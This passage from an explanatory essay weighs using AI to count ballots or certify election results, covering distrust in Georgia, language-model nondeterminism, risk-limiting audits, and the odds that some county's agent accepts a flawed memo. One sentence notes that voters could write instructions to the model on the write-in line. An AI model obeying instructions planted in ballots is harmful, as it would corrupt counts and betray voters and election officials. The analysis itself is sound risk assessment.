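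AI has added to the distrust in Georgia even though it was not used to count votes. In August 2026 a Princeton researcher claimed to have used an AI tool and public records to link thousands of voters to their ballots with relative certainty. The flaw threatened ballot secrecy but could not change a result. State officials told counties to redact some records, and a state board member proposed that poll workers shuffle ballots before scanning them, but the proposal failed. The board's vice chair said it would probably create more fear and distrust and asked how she would know that nothing fell out, according to The Georgia Sun's *Unusual proposal requiring Georgia election workers to 'shuffle' ballots at the polls*.

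### Would voters accept an AI that counts ballots?

The hand-count campaigns suggest that an AI counter would meet strong opposition. This evidence is indirect, because activists are not a cross-section of voters, and a poll about AI counting would be much better. The Brennan Center's surveys asked election officials about AI, and officials may be more or less comfortable with it than voters are. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Election Administration* (2024) warned that many AI tools were not accurate enough to tell voters when and where to vote. Models have improved a great deal since then, but voters who have seen a chatbot invent a polling place may still distrust them.

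Critics would also have a better case against AI than against scanners. A scanner applies a rule that its makers can write down, such as counting an oval if a certain share of it is dark. Before an election, officials can run test ballots with known votes through the scanner and check the totals. The scanner may still read a faint mark differently on two passes, but officials can find the threshold and change it.

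A language model has no such threshold. Its output usually involves some random choice, and even when developers turn that off, small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic can change the answer. In Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing tests, some models followed the rule in some runs and broke it in others. The company that built a model can read every number inside it and still be unable to state its rule for half-erased marks. Critics of Dominion complain that its code is secret. A state could fix that by requiring the company to disclose the code, but disclosing a language model's numbers would not make its rule readable.

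A ballot could also contain instructions to the model, since voters can write whatever they like on the write-in line and somebody would eventually try it.

### What paper ballots could fix

Even so, paper ballots and a risk-limiting audit could make an AI counter acceptable in principle, because the audit's guarantee does not depend on how the machine reached its answer. If the model misread many ballots, correcting its errors would take extra staff time, but the wrong candidate would be unlikely to win. Hand-marked ballots, which Georgia is considering, would strengthen this check because voters would make the paper record themselves.

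Election offices seem to have little reason to use AI to count ballots. Scanners are already fast, and in Wisconsin they made few errors except on write-in votes. The state's 2016 recount changed the totals for registered write-in candidates by 27%, compared with 0.17% for candidates printed on the ballot. One cause was that voters wrote in a name without filling in the oval beside it, so the scanner did not set the ballot aside. Software could find those votes by checking every ballot image and flagging handwriting for a person to read, without counting any votes itself.

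### Why legal judgment has no paper ballot

An audit works because there are many ballots, each with a mark that existed before the machine read it and that people from both parties can look at. Part of an agent's work on a certificate can be checked in a similar way, because staff can compare the certificate's totals with the canvass and its date with the election code.

Nobody can check the agent's decision about the director's memo by drawing a sample, because there is only one memo and one deadline. Lawyers could review the decision, but they may disagree, and there is no earlier record of the right answer. A court can settle the question, though possibly after the deadline.

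Repeated testing before the election helps less with an agent than with a scanner. If an agent rejected a memo like the director's in 98 of every 100 trials, and all 83 counties in Michigan used the agent and received the memo, the chance that at least one agent would accept it would be 1 − 0.98<sup>83</sup>, or about 81%, assuming the agents' answers were independent. A scanner that misread 2% of ballots would still usually produce the right winner, and an audit would probably reveal when it had not, but a county whose agent accepted the memo would miss its deadline.
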